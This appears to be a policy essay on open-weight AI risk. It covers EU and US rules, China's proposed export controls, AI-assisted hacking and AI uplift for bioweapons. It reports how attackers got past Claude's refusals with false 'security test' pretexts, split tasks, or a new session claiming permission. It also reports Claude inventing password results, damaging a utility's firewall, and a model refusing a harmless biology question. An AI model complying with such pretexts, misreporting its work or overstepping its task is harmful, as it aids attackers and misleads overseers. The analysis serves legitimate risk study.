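Since August 2025, the EU has required developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, give instructions to firms that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free and open-source models need to do only the last two (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, *Studying AI Act Mentions*, 2026). This exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, which the law presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. By ChinaTalk's figures, training the largest Chinese models took about twice that many, so publishing their weights wouldn't exempt them.

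Developers who publish a model on Hugging Face qualify for the exemption only if the licence lets people use, change and share the model freely and they publish information about its design and use. The researchers suspect that many people wrongly believe they are exempt. They searched more than 4.2 million description pages on Hugging Face in September 2026 and found that only 1,394, or 0.033 per cent, mentioned the AI Act in a relevant way. Most of these contained a short statement that the model complied or that somebody else was responsible for complying. One developer claimed that the law did not apply to him because his model had used too little computing power, citing a threshold that appears only in non-binding guidance.

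This is weak evidence about obedience, since the law doesn't require developers to mention it by name and many of the files on the site aren't general-purpose models. There was at least one sign that the law had changed a company's behavior. The developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion said it had retired versions 2.0 and 2.1 partly to prepare for the Act.

Users have tried to enforce the law themselves, without much success. The researchers found 15 discussions that accused somebody of violating the Act. One user had started ten of them, and others reported him as a spammer in three.

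The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models only since 2 August 2026, which is too recent to show how developers behave when they can be fined. The EU has also postponed its requirements for high-risk uses of AI to 2027 and 2028, so companies don't have to meet them yet.

A US export rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. It did not cover published weights, which anyone abroad could already download, and the government withdrew the rule four months later.

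The Trump administration later set up a voluntary safety review for new models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that the review apparently excludes open-weight models, partly because Nvidia and an association of smaller technology firms campaigned for them. He finds the exclusion hard to justify. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached an outside company's systems and altered them. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt that version from the testing a closed model would get.

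A review is more urgent when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because the government can't halt the model's use afterwards as it can with a closed model. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's closed model Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security.

### China's draft and the problem of jurisdiction

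MacCarthy argues that governments could enforce a ban on dangerous open-weight models better than people assume, because most users get them from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. An American ban could bind all of these companies. He thinks foreign developers, customers and data centres are the main difficulty. He proposes cooperating with China and requiring every model to pass a safety review before anyone can sell it in the United States. This could work for firms that want American customers, but a foreign group that only wants to use the model would lose nothing by ignoring the requirement.

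The Chinese government can regulate many AI developers that the US government can't. On 16 October 2026, it proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. According to ChinaTalk, exporting a large model's core technology would require a licence if the model had used at least 10^26 calculations in training, had at least two trillion weights, or ranked among the world's best. Only four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, were known to exceed the size threshold. The draft would also ban exports of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets.

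China's Ministry of Commerce defends the country's proposed AI export controls with much the same argument as people who fear an unstoppable disaster. *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes a spokesperson warning that such technology could threaten humanity's shared security if non-state actors got hold of it.

But China's draft export curbs wouldn't end the release of open-weight models. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that they would exempt technology already in the public domain and give open-source projects automatic licences. A developer would have to register a release but could then usually go ahead. Much would depend on whether officials treated a general-purpose model with strong hacking skills as an attack tool. ChinaTalk adds that the exemption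 for public technology gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule takes effect.

Some Chinese AI firms have restricted their models since an export ban was proposed. A month after the announcement, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent had reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release. They also reported that Alibaba had launched its latest Qwen model without publishing the weights, although Qwen had been one of the most downloaded families of open-weight models in the world. Exporters already have to register the technologies on the list, but the ban was still only a proposal.

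The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the draft influenced these companies. Z.AI had held back GLM-5.3 for safety work in August, two months before the draft appeared. Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons for keeping its best model to itself.

### Large firms and criminals

Large firms respond quickly to a government that can make them lose money or customers. In May 2025, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and the next month Nvidia stopped selling to the company. An employer stopped using its hiring software in New York even though the city was barely enforcing the law. Large firms are much less dependable when they have only made a promise, particularly if keeping it would help a competitor. This is a reason to have binding rules and inspectors, and it gives some hope that both would work on the companies that develop and host AI models.

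Hardly any of this evidence concerns criminals. The students in New York searched employers' websites, and Wang and colleagues read companies' public documents. A gang that runs a modified model on its own computer publishes nothing like this, so such studies would miss it. That could make compliance look better than it is, while employers that publish nothing and have no hiring software can make it look worse.

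Chip smugglers are the closest to criminals of any group in the record, but they are unusually easy to catch. They have to buy bulky machines from a few manufacturers, ship them across borders and move large payments through banks. They also smuggle for profit, so 20 years in prison is a serious threat to them. Someone who downloads a model to commit a massacre has no shipments to hide and may not expect to survive. Even if the police caught every smuggler, they would learn little about their chances of finding such a person.

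## Could hackers cause a catastrophe with widely available AI?

A hacker needs tools, skill, time and a target with a weakness, but no bulky materials. An AI model can supply the tools and part of the skill. Criminals and spies have used AI this way for long enough that this fear is easier to judge from evidence than the fear of an AI-made pandemic. Their attacks have led to many data thefts and ransom demands, but a catastrophe would require much more.

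### The stages of an attack

Attackers usually begin by choosing a target and studying it from outside. They prepare their tools and get in through a security flaw, a stolen password or an employee they have fooled. They then move from the first computer to more important ones, trying not to set off alarms. Finally, they carry out their goal, which may be copying data, encrypting it for ransom, wiping it or tampering with machinery.

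AI has so far helped hackers most with preparing attacks. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69 per cent of the users had used Claude to build their tools and 65 per cent to disguise files or code. Only 6.5 per cent had used it to move between computers inside a network, a step in which attackers have to react to a live system and a mistake can expose them.

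That may be changing. The share of users Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second, as more of them used the model inside networks they had already entered. But Guru and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, chose accounts with enough detail to classify and scored them on the company's own scale. They accept better detection may explain part of the rise.

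### What turns a break-in into a catastrophe

Most break-ins hurt one organisation, which loses data or money and recovers. The danger grows when many organisations fail together, which can happen if they use the same software or depend on the same supplier. Suppose a country has 50 teams that can restore a sabotaged waterworks, and each job takes four days. If one waterworks fails, it is running again in four days. If 700 fail on the same night, the last repairs finish after 56 days, even though the damage at each is no worse.

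Physical damage takes longer to repair than software damage. A technician can wipe an infected computer and reinstall its software in an afternoon, while a large power transformer may take more than a year to replace. Essential services also depend on one another. Pumps and card terminals need electricity, hospitals need water and electricity, and hospital backup generators need fuel deliveries. People can cope without power for a few hours, but a few weeks without it in winter could kill many.

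### WannaCry and NotPetya

In 2017, two outbreaks of malicious software showed how far an attack can spread when thousands of organisations share a weakness. Both used EternalBlue, a stolen tool built by the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, to exploit a flaw in Windows. The NSA had found the flaw and reportedly used the tool for about five years without telling Microsoft. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers, whose members nobody has publicly identified, obtained EternalBlue and published it on 14 April, a month after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw.

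WannaCry, which encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom, began spreading on 12 May. EternalBlue let it move from one vulnerable computer to the next without anyone clicking on anything, and it infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted about a third of the health service's hospital trusts, and the National Audit Office estimated that they and other providers cancelled about 19,000 appointments. Ghafur and colleagues (2019) compared hospital records and found no rise in deaths. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

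NotPetya followed on 27 June. According to the same two governments, Russian military intelligence hid it in an update to an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but paying didn't bring the files back. It spread through the networks of international companies with offices in Ukraine, and the shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers, which took ten days. The White House put the worldwide damage at $10 billion.

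Microsoft's customers had eight weeks to install the patch before WannaCry and fifteen before NotPetya. Many didn't, because updating a computer means restarting it and can break an old program that the organisation relies on. Some computers ran versions of Windows so old that Microsoft didn't issue a free patch for them until the WannaCry outbreak. The patch only partly protected against NotPetya, which also collected passwords from infected computers and used them to log in to patched ones, so one unpatched computer could expose a whole company.

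On WannaCry's first day, a British security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, noticed that the program tried to contact a web address that nobody owned. He registered the address, which unexpectedly made new copies of WannaCry shut down. NotPetya had no such switch, but it spread mainly within networks it had already entered, so it soon ran out of computers to infect. Its victims rebuilt their systems from backups.

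EternalBlue was unstoppable in the sense that the NSA could not withdraw it after the leak, and criminals went on using it for years. Even so, prompt patching would have prevented most of the infections, and people did stop both outbreaks. Hutchins was lucky, though, that WannaCry's makers had left a way to stop it.

Nobody can take back a published AI model or a leaked exploit. However, Microsoft needed only one patch to close the flaw that EternalBlue used, while someone with a model that is good at finding flaws can look for new ones. The 2017 attackers also appear to have been states with their own trained hackers. The leak saved them work, whereas AI might give a similar ability to people without such staff.

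### Spies and criminals with AI

The best-known AI-assisted attack so far was also the work of a state, according to Anthropic. The company's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used Claude against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators told the model that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences, and they split each attack into small jobs that looked harmless on their own.

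In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work and approving the exploit's use. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. But the group broke into only "a handful" of its targets. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a discovery, so people had to check its results.

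Outside experts were sceptical. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces others would need to look for the attack in their own networks, and said that defenders already knew how to detect the methods it described. Dan Tentler, who founded the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. Anthropic also sells AI for defence, so it benefits if customers believe that AI attacks are formidable. These objections leave open how much Claude added to what a well-funded spy agency could already do, though they don't show that the campaign never happened. The estimate that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work doesn't measure how hard that work was.

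By 2026, ordinary criminals were working in much the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One of them broke into a software provider and used that access to steal data from about 200 of its customers. In another part of the operation, the attackers collected login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

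Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* (2026) reports that a suspected ransomware operator used Claude in break-ins at six organisations in June. When he asked which of one victim's databases mattered most, Claude ranked them. During another break-in, Claude refused to continue because nobody had confirmed that he was allowed to test the system. He opened a new session and said he had permission, and Claude complied.

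All of these attackers used a closed model. In other attacks, outsiders don't know which model the criminals used. The security company Bitdefender concluded that an AI had helped a ransomware gang encrypt 37 machines at a group of British schools in September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate*. Bitdefender inferred this because a completely rewritten command arrived as quickly as a small correction would have.

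Another company, Sysdig, believes it has found the first ransomware attack run by an AI agent, which it calls JadePuffer. ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* reports that a person still chose the victim, set up the equipment and supplied the first passwords. The agent did the rest, and recovered from a failed login in 31 seconds. But it encrypted the victim's database in a way that meant paying the ransom wouldn't have recovered the data. The ransom note also gave a Bitcoin address that often appears in online tutorials, so the criminal may not have been able to collect the ransom. An AI's mistakes can also do more damage than its user wants, as happened to the operator who used Claude when the model changed the settings of an Australian energy utility's firewall and knocked it offline.

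The clearest evidence about open-weight models concerns ARTEX, a free program that directs AI agents to break into networks. Its developer published it in July 2026, supposedly for authorised security testing, and took it down on 8 October after criminals adopted it, but copies still circulate. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* reports that the FBI warned in November that some attackers using ARTEX had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. They stole the personal data of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

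ARTEX works with closed and open-weight models, but the FBI found that attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models, which were cheap, capable and apparently helped anyone who described the job as a security test. It isn't clear whether the attackers ran downloaded copies or paid for a service. The scale of the harm is also uncertain. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* says that one campaign gave attackers access to more than 2,250 customers of a backup service, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* says that they tried to enter that many customers' accounts.

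Most of the detailed accounts involve closed models, partly because only their developers can monitor use, so the record probably understates criminal use of open-weight models. Anthropic banned the spies' accounts and warned their targets, but a criminal can get around a ban by using somebody else's account. One ShinyHunters affiliate used an access key stolen from a victim to attack other organisations for about three weeks.

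### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Defenders have benefited from powerful hacking tools before. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs to see what makes it fail. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. They have still made software safer, because developers ran them on their own products and fixed what they found.

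Developers also know their systems better than an intruder does. They usually have the source code, the human-readable text of a program, and can test it as long as they like without being caught. When they find a flaw, they can write a single patch for all their customers, and attackers can no longer use that flaw against anyone who installs it.

A capable AI model can help with more of an attack than a fuzzer can. A fuzzer reports that a program has crashed, and a person then has to work out whether an attacker could use the crash. The model can do some of that work and then help with the break-in. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that AI may upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, as the early internet did when 15-year-olds could knock leading shopping sites offline.

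An attacker also needs to find only one unfixed flaw. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, its developer has a 90 per cent chance of finding and fixing each one, and an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of finding any that remains. For each flaw, there is then a 1 per cent chance that the developer misses it and the attacker finds it. The chance that the attacker finds at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. If the developer fixes 99 per cent of the flaws, that chance falls to about 10 per cent. It could be lower if both sides use similar AI models, because the attacker would tend to find flaws that the developer had already fixed.

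But a patch helps only the customers who install it, and in 2026 some of the most disruptive attackers didn't need an undiscovered flaw. In July, hackers whom officials linked to Iran disrupted water systems in a dozen American states and shut down a small British power plant for four days. They targeted the small computers that control industrial machinery, many of which are decades old. CBS News' *Iran-linked hackers blamed for taking down U.K. power plant for first time* reports that Iranian-linked hackers have been scanning the internet for exposed controllers and trying their default passwords. Small utilities with few or no security staff are often responsible for securing these devices.

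In October, hackers turned up the temperature in commercial refrigerators at about 700 sites across France in a single night. At least 15 fires broke out, and one supermarket owner thought the losses could reach tens of millions of euros, according to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*. The firm behind many of the refrigerators said several were obsolete or ran outdated software. Iran denied responsibility, as WBJB's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026) reports.

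These methods were simple enough to work without AI, but AI could let many more people use them and let each attacker try far more targets. The FBI considers ARTEX particularly good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services. AI also makes it easier to get past antivirus software. Anthropic found that a Russian espionage group had set up AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and keep rewriting it until they no longer did.

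Simulated networks like AISI's, which had no active defenders, can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more. ARTEX, for example, is noisy, so a well-run company might detect it in time. A simulation may also lack backups and engineers who can run a plant by hand. But it may also leave out weaknesses that help an attacker, such as reused passwords and machines that nobody remembers installing.

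A big software company with its own security team may well gain more from AI than its attackers do, but a small hospital or waterworks probably won't, at least for some years. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk. Giving developers early access to a new model can help them write patches sooner, but a waterworks with no technician has nobody to install them.

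### Disruption or mass death?

Cyberattacks sometimes kill people, mostly by delaying their medical care. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, from 2016 to 2021. Hospitals remain common targets. *Qilin ransomware racks up 168 healthcare victims* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that one Russia-based gang had hit that many healthcare organisations by the end of June 2026, and that AI is speeding up attacks on the systems hospital staff use to log in from home. More such attacks would cause more deaths, but the deaths would be spread across many hospitals and months.

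To kill thousands at once, hackers would most plausibly have to cut off electricity or water across a large region and keep it off. So far they have caused only brief or local failures. In December 2015, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and crews restored it within about six hours by operating the substations by hand. The British power plant that hackers shut for four days had an output "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity", according to a government source quoted in Ynetnews' *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days in unprecedented cyberattack*. The attacks on American waterworks caused flooding and a loss of pressure, and some authorities told residents to boil their water.

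A winter storm in Texas gives some idea of what a worse attack might do. In February 2021, it left more than four million homes and businesses without power, some for days in freezing weather. State health officials counted 246 deaths from the storm, though the power cuts didn't cause all of them. A longer blackout over a larger area could kill thousands. To cause one, hackers would have to disable many power stations or substations at once and then stop engineers from restarting them, or destroy equipment that is hard to replace. WannaCry spread so widely because so many computers ran the same version of Windows. Power stations differ more from one another, although the attack in France shows what can happen when hundreds of sites use similar controllers.

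Hacking could cause mass death, but there is far better evidence for costly disruption, which has already happened several times without much help from AI. Nothing hackers have done comes close to Bostrom's threshold of more than a billion deaths. Most criminals want money and would gain nothing from a long blackout. A terrorist might want one, but would need a model that could help with the engineering of particular power stations as well as with breaking into their networks.

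## Could AI help a small group start a pandemic?

Biology fits the fear of an unstoppable disaster better than hacking does. Contagious pathogens and malicious software can both copy themselves, but a software company can send one patch to every computer, and nobody can vaccinate people that fast. If each infected person infects two others about five days later, one case leads to about 1,000 new infections around day 50 and about a million around day 100.

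An outbreak slows as people become immune or avoid one another. If each infected person passes the disease to only 0.9 others on average, one case leads to about ten in total before the outbreak dies out. An attacker therefore needs a disease that spreads well despite people's precautions, and many of the deadliest germs don't spread that well.

The World Health Organization estimated that the covid-19 pandemic caused about 14.9 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. Causing another pandemic on that scale would be the deadliest terrorist attack in history. Bostrom's threshold for devastating civilization is about 80 times as many deaths, so his "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario would require a far deadlier disease.

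An attacker also can't control whom a contagious disease infects, so a group that wants territory or money has little to gain from an illness that will reach its own supporters. Most states have renounced biological weapons in the Biological Weapons Convention. The most likely culprits are the few people who want destruction for its own sake.

### Why instructions are not enough

A small group would need more than information to start a pandemic. Olvera points out in *Tacit Knowledge* that scientists published instructions for most of the relevant techniques long ago. The group would also need materials, equipment, somewhere to work without attracting attention, and members who can do the work. Much of that work depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching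 somebody experienced and failing many times. Students may need more than 50 attempts to master even a basic skill like moving a small, exact amount of liquid.

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological threats, argue that people rely too much on this obstacle. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a teacher or weeks without one, and a whole procedure in weeks to months. Working out why an experiment failed takes years of experience if nobody has described that kind of failure before. They believe that the simplest forms of misuse require only the basic skills, which are common. American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022.

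Outsiders can't easily check what the simplest forms of misuse require without details that nobody should publish. If Jia and colleagues are right, a great many people already have the skills, and hardly any have used them to kill. That would suggest that the wish to kill is rarer than the skill, and that AI matters most for the few who have the wish but not the skill.

Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, thinks expert judgment is hard to do without. He says a scientist has to know what went wrong in a delicate experiment and how to fix it, which a textbook alone can't teach. An AI model might be able to teach this, because a user can describe the failure and ask for advice.

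### A rich sect that failed

Aum Shinrikyo came closer than almost any other terrorist group to having everything except that judgment. In the early 1990s the Japanese sect had thousands of members, university-trained scientists, and a fortune usually estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that the world was about to end. The sect tried several times to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo, but these attacks are not known to have killed anyone. Later analysis showed that the anthrax was an animal vaccine strain that is practically harmless to people.

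The sect had more success with chemical weapons. In 1994 it killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto with the nerve agent sarin, and in March 1995 it released sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. Its leaders had planned to do far more harm than this, and the sect had built a factory meant to make sarin by the ton. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for the Center for a New American Security, concluded in 2011 that chemical weapons seem to be easier for terrorists to obtain than biological ones.

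Aum's failure shows that money, scientific degrees and murderous intent weren't enough at the time, but we can't tell from one case how often such a group would fail. Asahara surrounded himself with people who told him what he wanted to hear, and a better-run group might have noticed its mistakes. Some were specific enough that an outside adviser might have spotted them, and people fear an AI could play that role. Laboratory tools have also become much cheaper since then. Neither of the sect's biological weapons would have spread from person to person, so we can learn little from its attempts about how hard it is to start a pandemic.

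The anthrax letters of 2001 suggest the opposite. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory sent them alone, although a panel of scientists later found that the laboratory evidence couldn't settle the matter. If the FBI was right, one expert with a good laboratory did what a wealthy sect could not. Lack of expertise would then have been the main obstacle, and an AI that supplied that expertise could make a large difference.

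### 153 beginners in a laboratory

AI models already outperform experts on written tests. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about what to do when experiments go wrong. Experts who took parts of it averaged 22 per cent, while the latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent, according to Hindustan Times. Beginners who could consult models scored only 28 per cent, so they missed much of the help the models could have given. Still, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which tested these beginners, found that they were about four times as accurate as beginners without models across several such tests.

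Laboratory work is very different from answering questions on a screen. The best evidence on whether AI helps with laboratory work comes from an experiment by the research organisation Active Site, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks modelled on making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology questions switched off. Participants received only safety training and some general lessons in using AI.

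The main result was the share of people who completed all three core tasks.

| | Internet alone | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The models made no detectable difference to the main result, which surprised most of the experts. But participants with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69 per cent completed one of the core tasks, against 55 per cent of the others. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that a model made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a slight hindrance, nothing, or more than a doubling.

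Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that so few people finished that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. The trial is therefore good evidence against a huge effect but does little to rule out a moderate one.

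The conditions also differed from those of a real plot. Success was easier because the researchers provided the laboratory and materials, and participants didn't have to combine the separate tasks into a single project. But the participants worked alone and had only 39 four-hour sessions, or about four working weeks, while a determined group could practise for years.

Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most useful resource, which suggests that they needed to see how a task was done. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis by researchers from SecureBio and the RAND Corporation, found that a lack of manual skill was only part of the problem. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials before starting the practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the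 right materials, but their notebooks showed that only 29 used the right materials and method in their last attempt. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate at the practical stage could have been as high as 41 per cent, rather than the 21 per cent implied by the original count.

Wrong advice from the models caused some of the failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. Newer models also answer badly worded questions better. A repeat of the trial might therefore find more uplift, though better advice doesn't guarantee that a beginner will succeed in the lab. The participants who chose correctly may also have already been the most capable, in which case the others would have done worse than 41 per cent even with good advice.

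Testing the models on more questions cannot settle this. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes for METR (2026), which tests advanced AI, that companies used to rule out danger by showing that their models did worse than experts on biology tests. The models now do better than experts on most of these tests, so a high score doesn't show whether a beginner could use that knowledge. He proposes laboratory trials about twice a year. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was under way. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with newer models as future work.

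Even if AI made beginners much better at laboratory work, the risk of an outbreak would rise by a smaller factor. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. This is an informed guess, but it makes sense because a beginner who becomes five times as good in the laboratory still needs the materials and the wish to kill.

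### What developers conclude about their own models

Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions during 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. Active Site's participants used models from that year and got no clear benefit on the main measure. The two findings are compatible, because a talented beginner might occasionally succeed even if the average beginner fails.

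Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological danger. CB-1 covers help with making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with creating new ones. MCNAIR, which published an outside review of one of the company's decisions, describes CB-2 as the point at which a well-funded team could use a model in place of extremely specialised experts.

In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It later gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections against chemical and biological misuse, according to its own summary of its tests. In June, it had also judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", a description that fits a state programme or a sect as rich as Aum better than an angry student.

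These judgments rest on both automated tests and exercises with human participants. MCNAIR found that the decision on a later model, Mythos 5.1, depended heavily on the human exercises, and that the newest automated test for CB-2 it knew of dated from May. Human exercises are slow and expensive, so a company that releases a new model every month or two will be tempted to rely on old ones. The company also decides whether its own model has crossed the threshold, and a model that has may be harder to sell. But Anthropic admitted that the decision was close, which brought it no obvious benefit.

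### Checking orders for DNA

Someone who learns from an AI model how to make a pathogen still has to produce it. Laboratories often order custom-made DNA from specialised suppliers. These suppliers are a chokepoint because there are few of them compared with the number of people who can download a model. When a supplier screens an order, it compares the requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is. It then fills the order, delays it for further questions or refuses it, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains. Screening doesn't stop someone who steals a pathogen from a laboratory.

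Many DNA suppliers voluntarily screen orders for dangerous sequences, but tests of this screening have gone badly. In 2006 a Guardian reporter bought part of the smallpox genome by post, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. In 2024, Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that it had ordered disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers and that 36 had sent them. Pieces of DNA are far from a working virus, but screening is meant to catch such orders.

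Screening software has improved since then. AI can redesign a dangerous protein so that its genetic sequence no longer closely resembles the original, which makes a simple comparison less reliable. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested this method on four screening programs that had recently been strengthened against it. Two reliably detected even very short pieces, and the other two improved after an upgrade. The results show what good software can do, but not whether a particular supplier has installed it or takes its warnings seriously.

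The US government has so far required DNA screening mainly as a condition of federal funding. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes a policy the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify their customers and report flagged orders. Laboratory machines that print DNA must block any job that an approved screening program hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. Institutions that break the rules can lose their federal funding for up to five years.

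The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a supplier with only private customers doesn't have to screen. Terrorists are unlikely to have federal funding, so the policy would affect them only if their supplier also served federal grantees and chose to screen all its customers.

Congress could close this gap, and it would face unusually little opposition. Two bipartisan bills would extend screening, but neither had passed by mid-November. Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies are among the DNA companies that Senator Cotton's office lists as supporters of the Senate bill. Responsible suppliers have a commercial reason to want a law, since they now compete with firms that save money by skipping the checks. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic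 and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June calling for mandatory screening. California is considering its own law, but an executive of a DNA supplier writes in The Scientist that customers could easily get around rules that vary by state.

Customers could also order from abroad. About 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and says American rules could spread through trade, because foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell in the United States. Suppliers that don't want American customers would not have this incentive to screen.

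Screening can be useful even if some suppliers don't take part. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, which funds work in this field. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

Suppose 80 per cent of suppliers screen orders, and each of these catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones. A dangerous order to a randomly chosen supplier would be caught 72 per cent of the time. Someone who tried five suppliers would have an 81 per cent chance of getting at least one order through, but a 99.8 per cent chance of triggering at least one alarm. Screening at this level would therefore work much better as a warning system than as a barrier, provided that suppliers report suspicious orders and the police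 act on them quickly. The warning fails if the buyer knows which suppliers don't screen, so Sentinel Bio wants to keep buyers unsure.

### When the model can be downloaded

Righetti's proposal for two trials a year assumes that a company can tighten a model's safeguards if a new trial gives alarming results. He therefore accepts a few months of somewhat higher risk between trials, but he says the argument fails for a release that nobody can reverse.

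Judging by CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, open-weight models have probably already passed the level at which developers of closed models added extra safeguards in 2025. But those results concern general ability, and there is little evidence on skill in biology. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (September 2026), a researcher's blog post, compared answers to a harmless question about a laboratory technique. An expert scored the best answers from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 85 per cent and the answer from Opus 5 at 75 per cent. Opus 5.5 refused to answer on safety grounds. One question and one judge can't establish a ranking, but the example shows that safeguards can hinder legitimate scientists, and that these scientists, like anyone else, can easily use open models instead.

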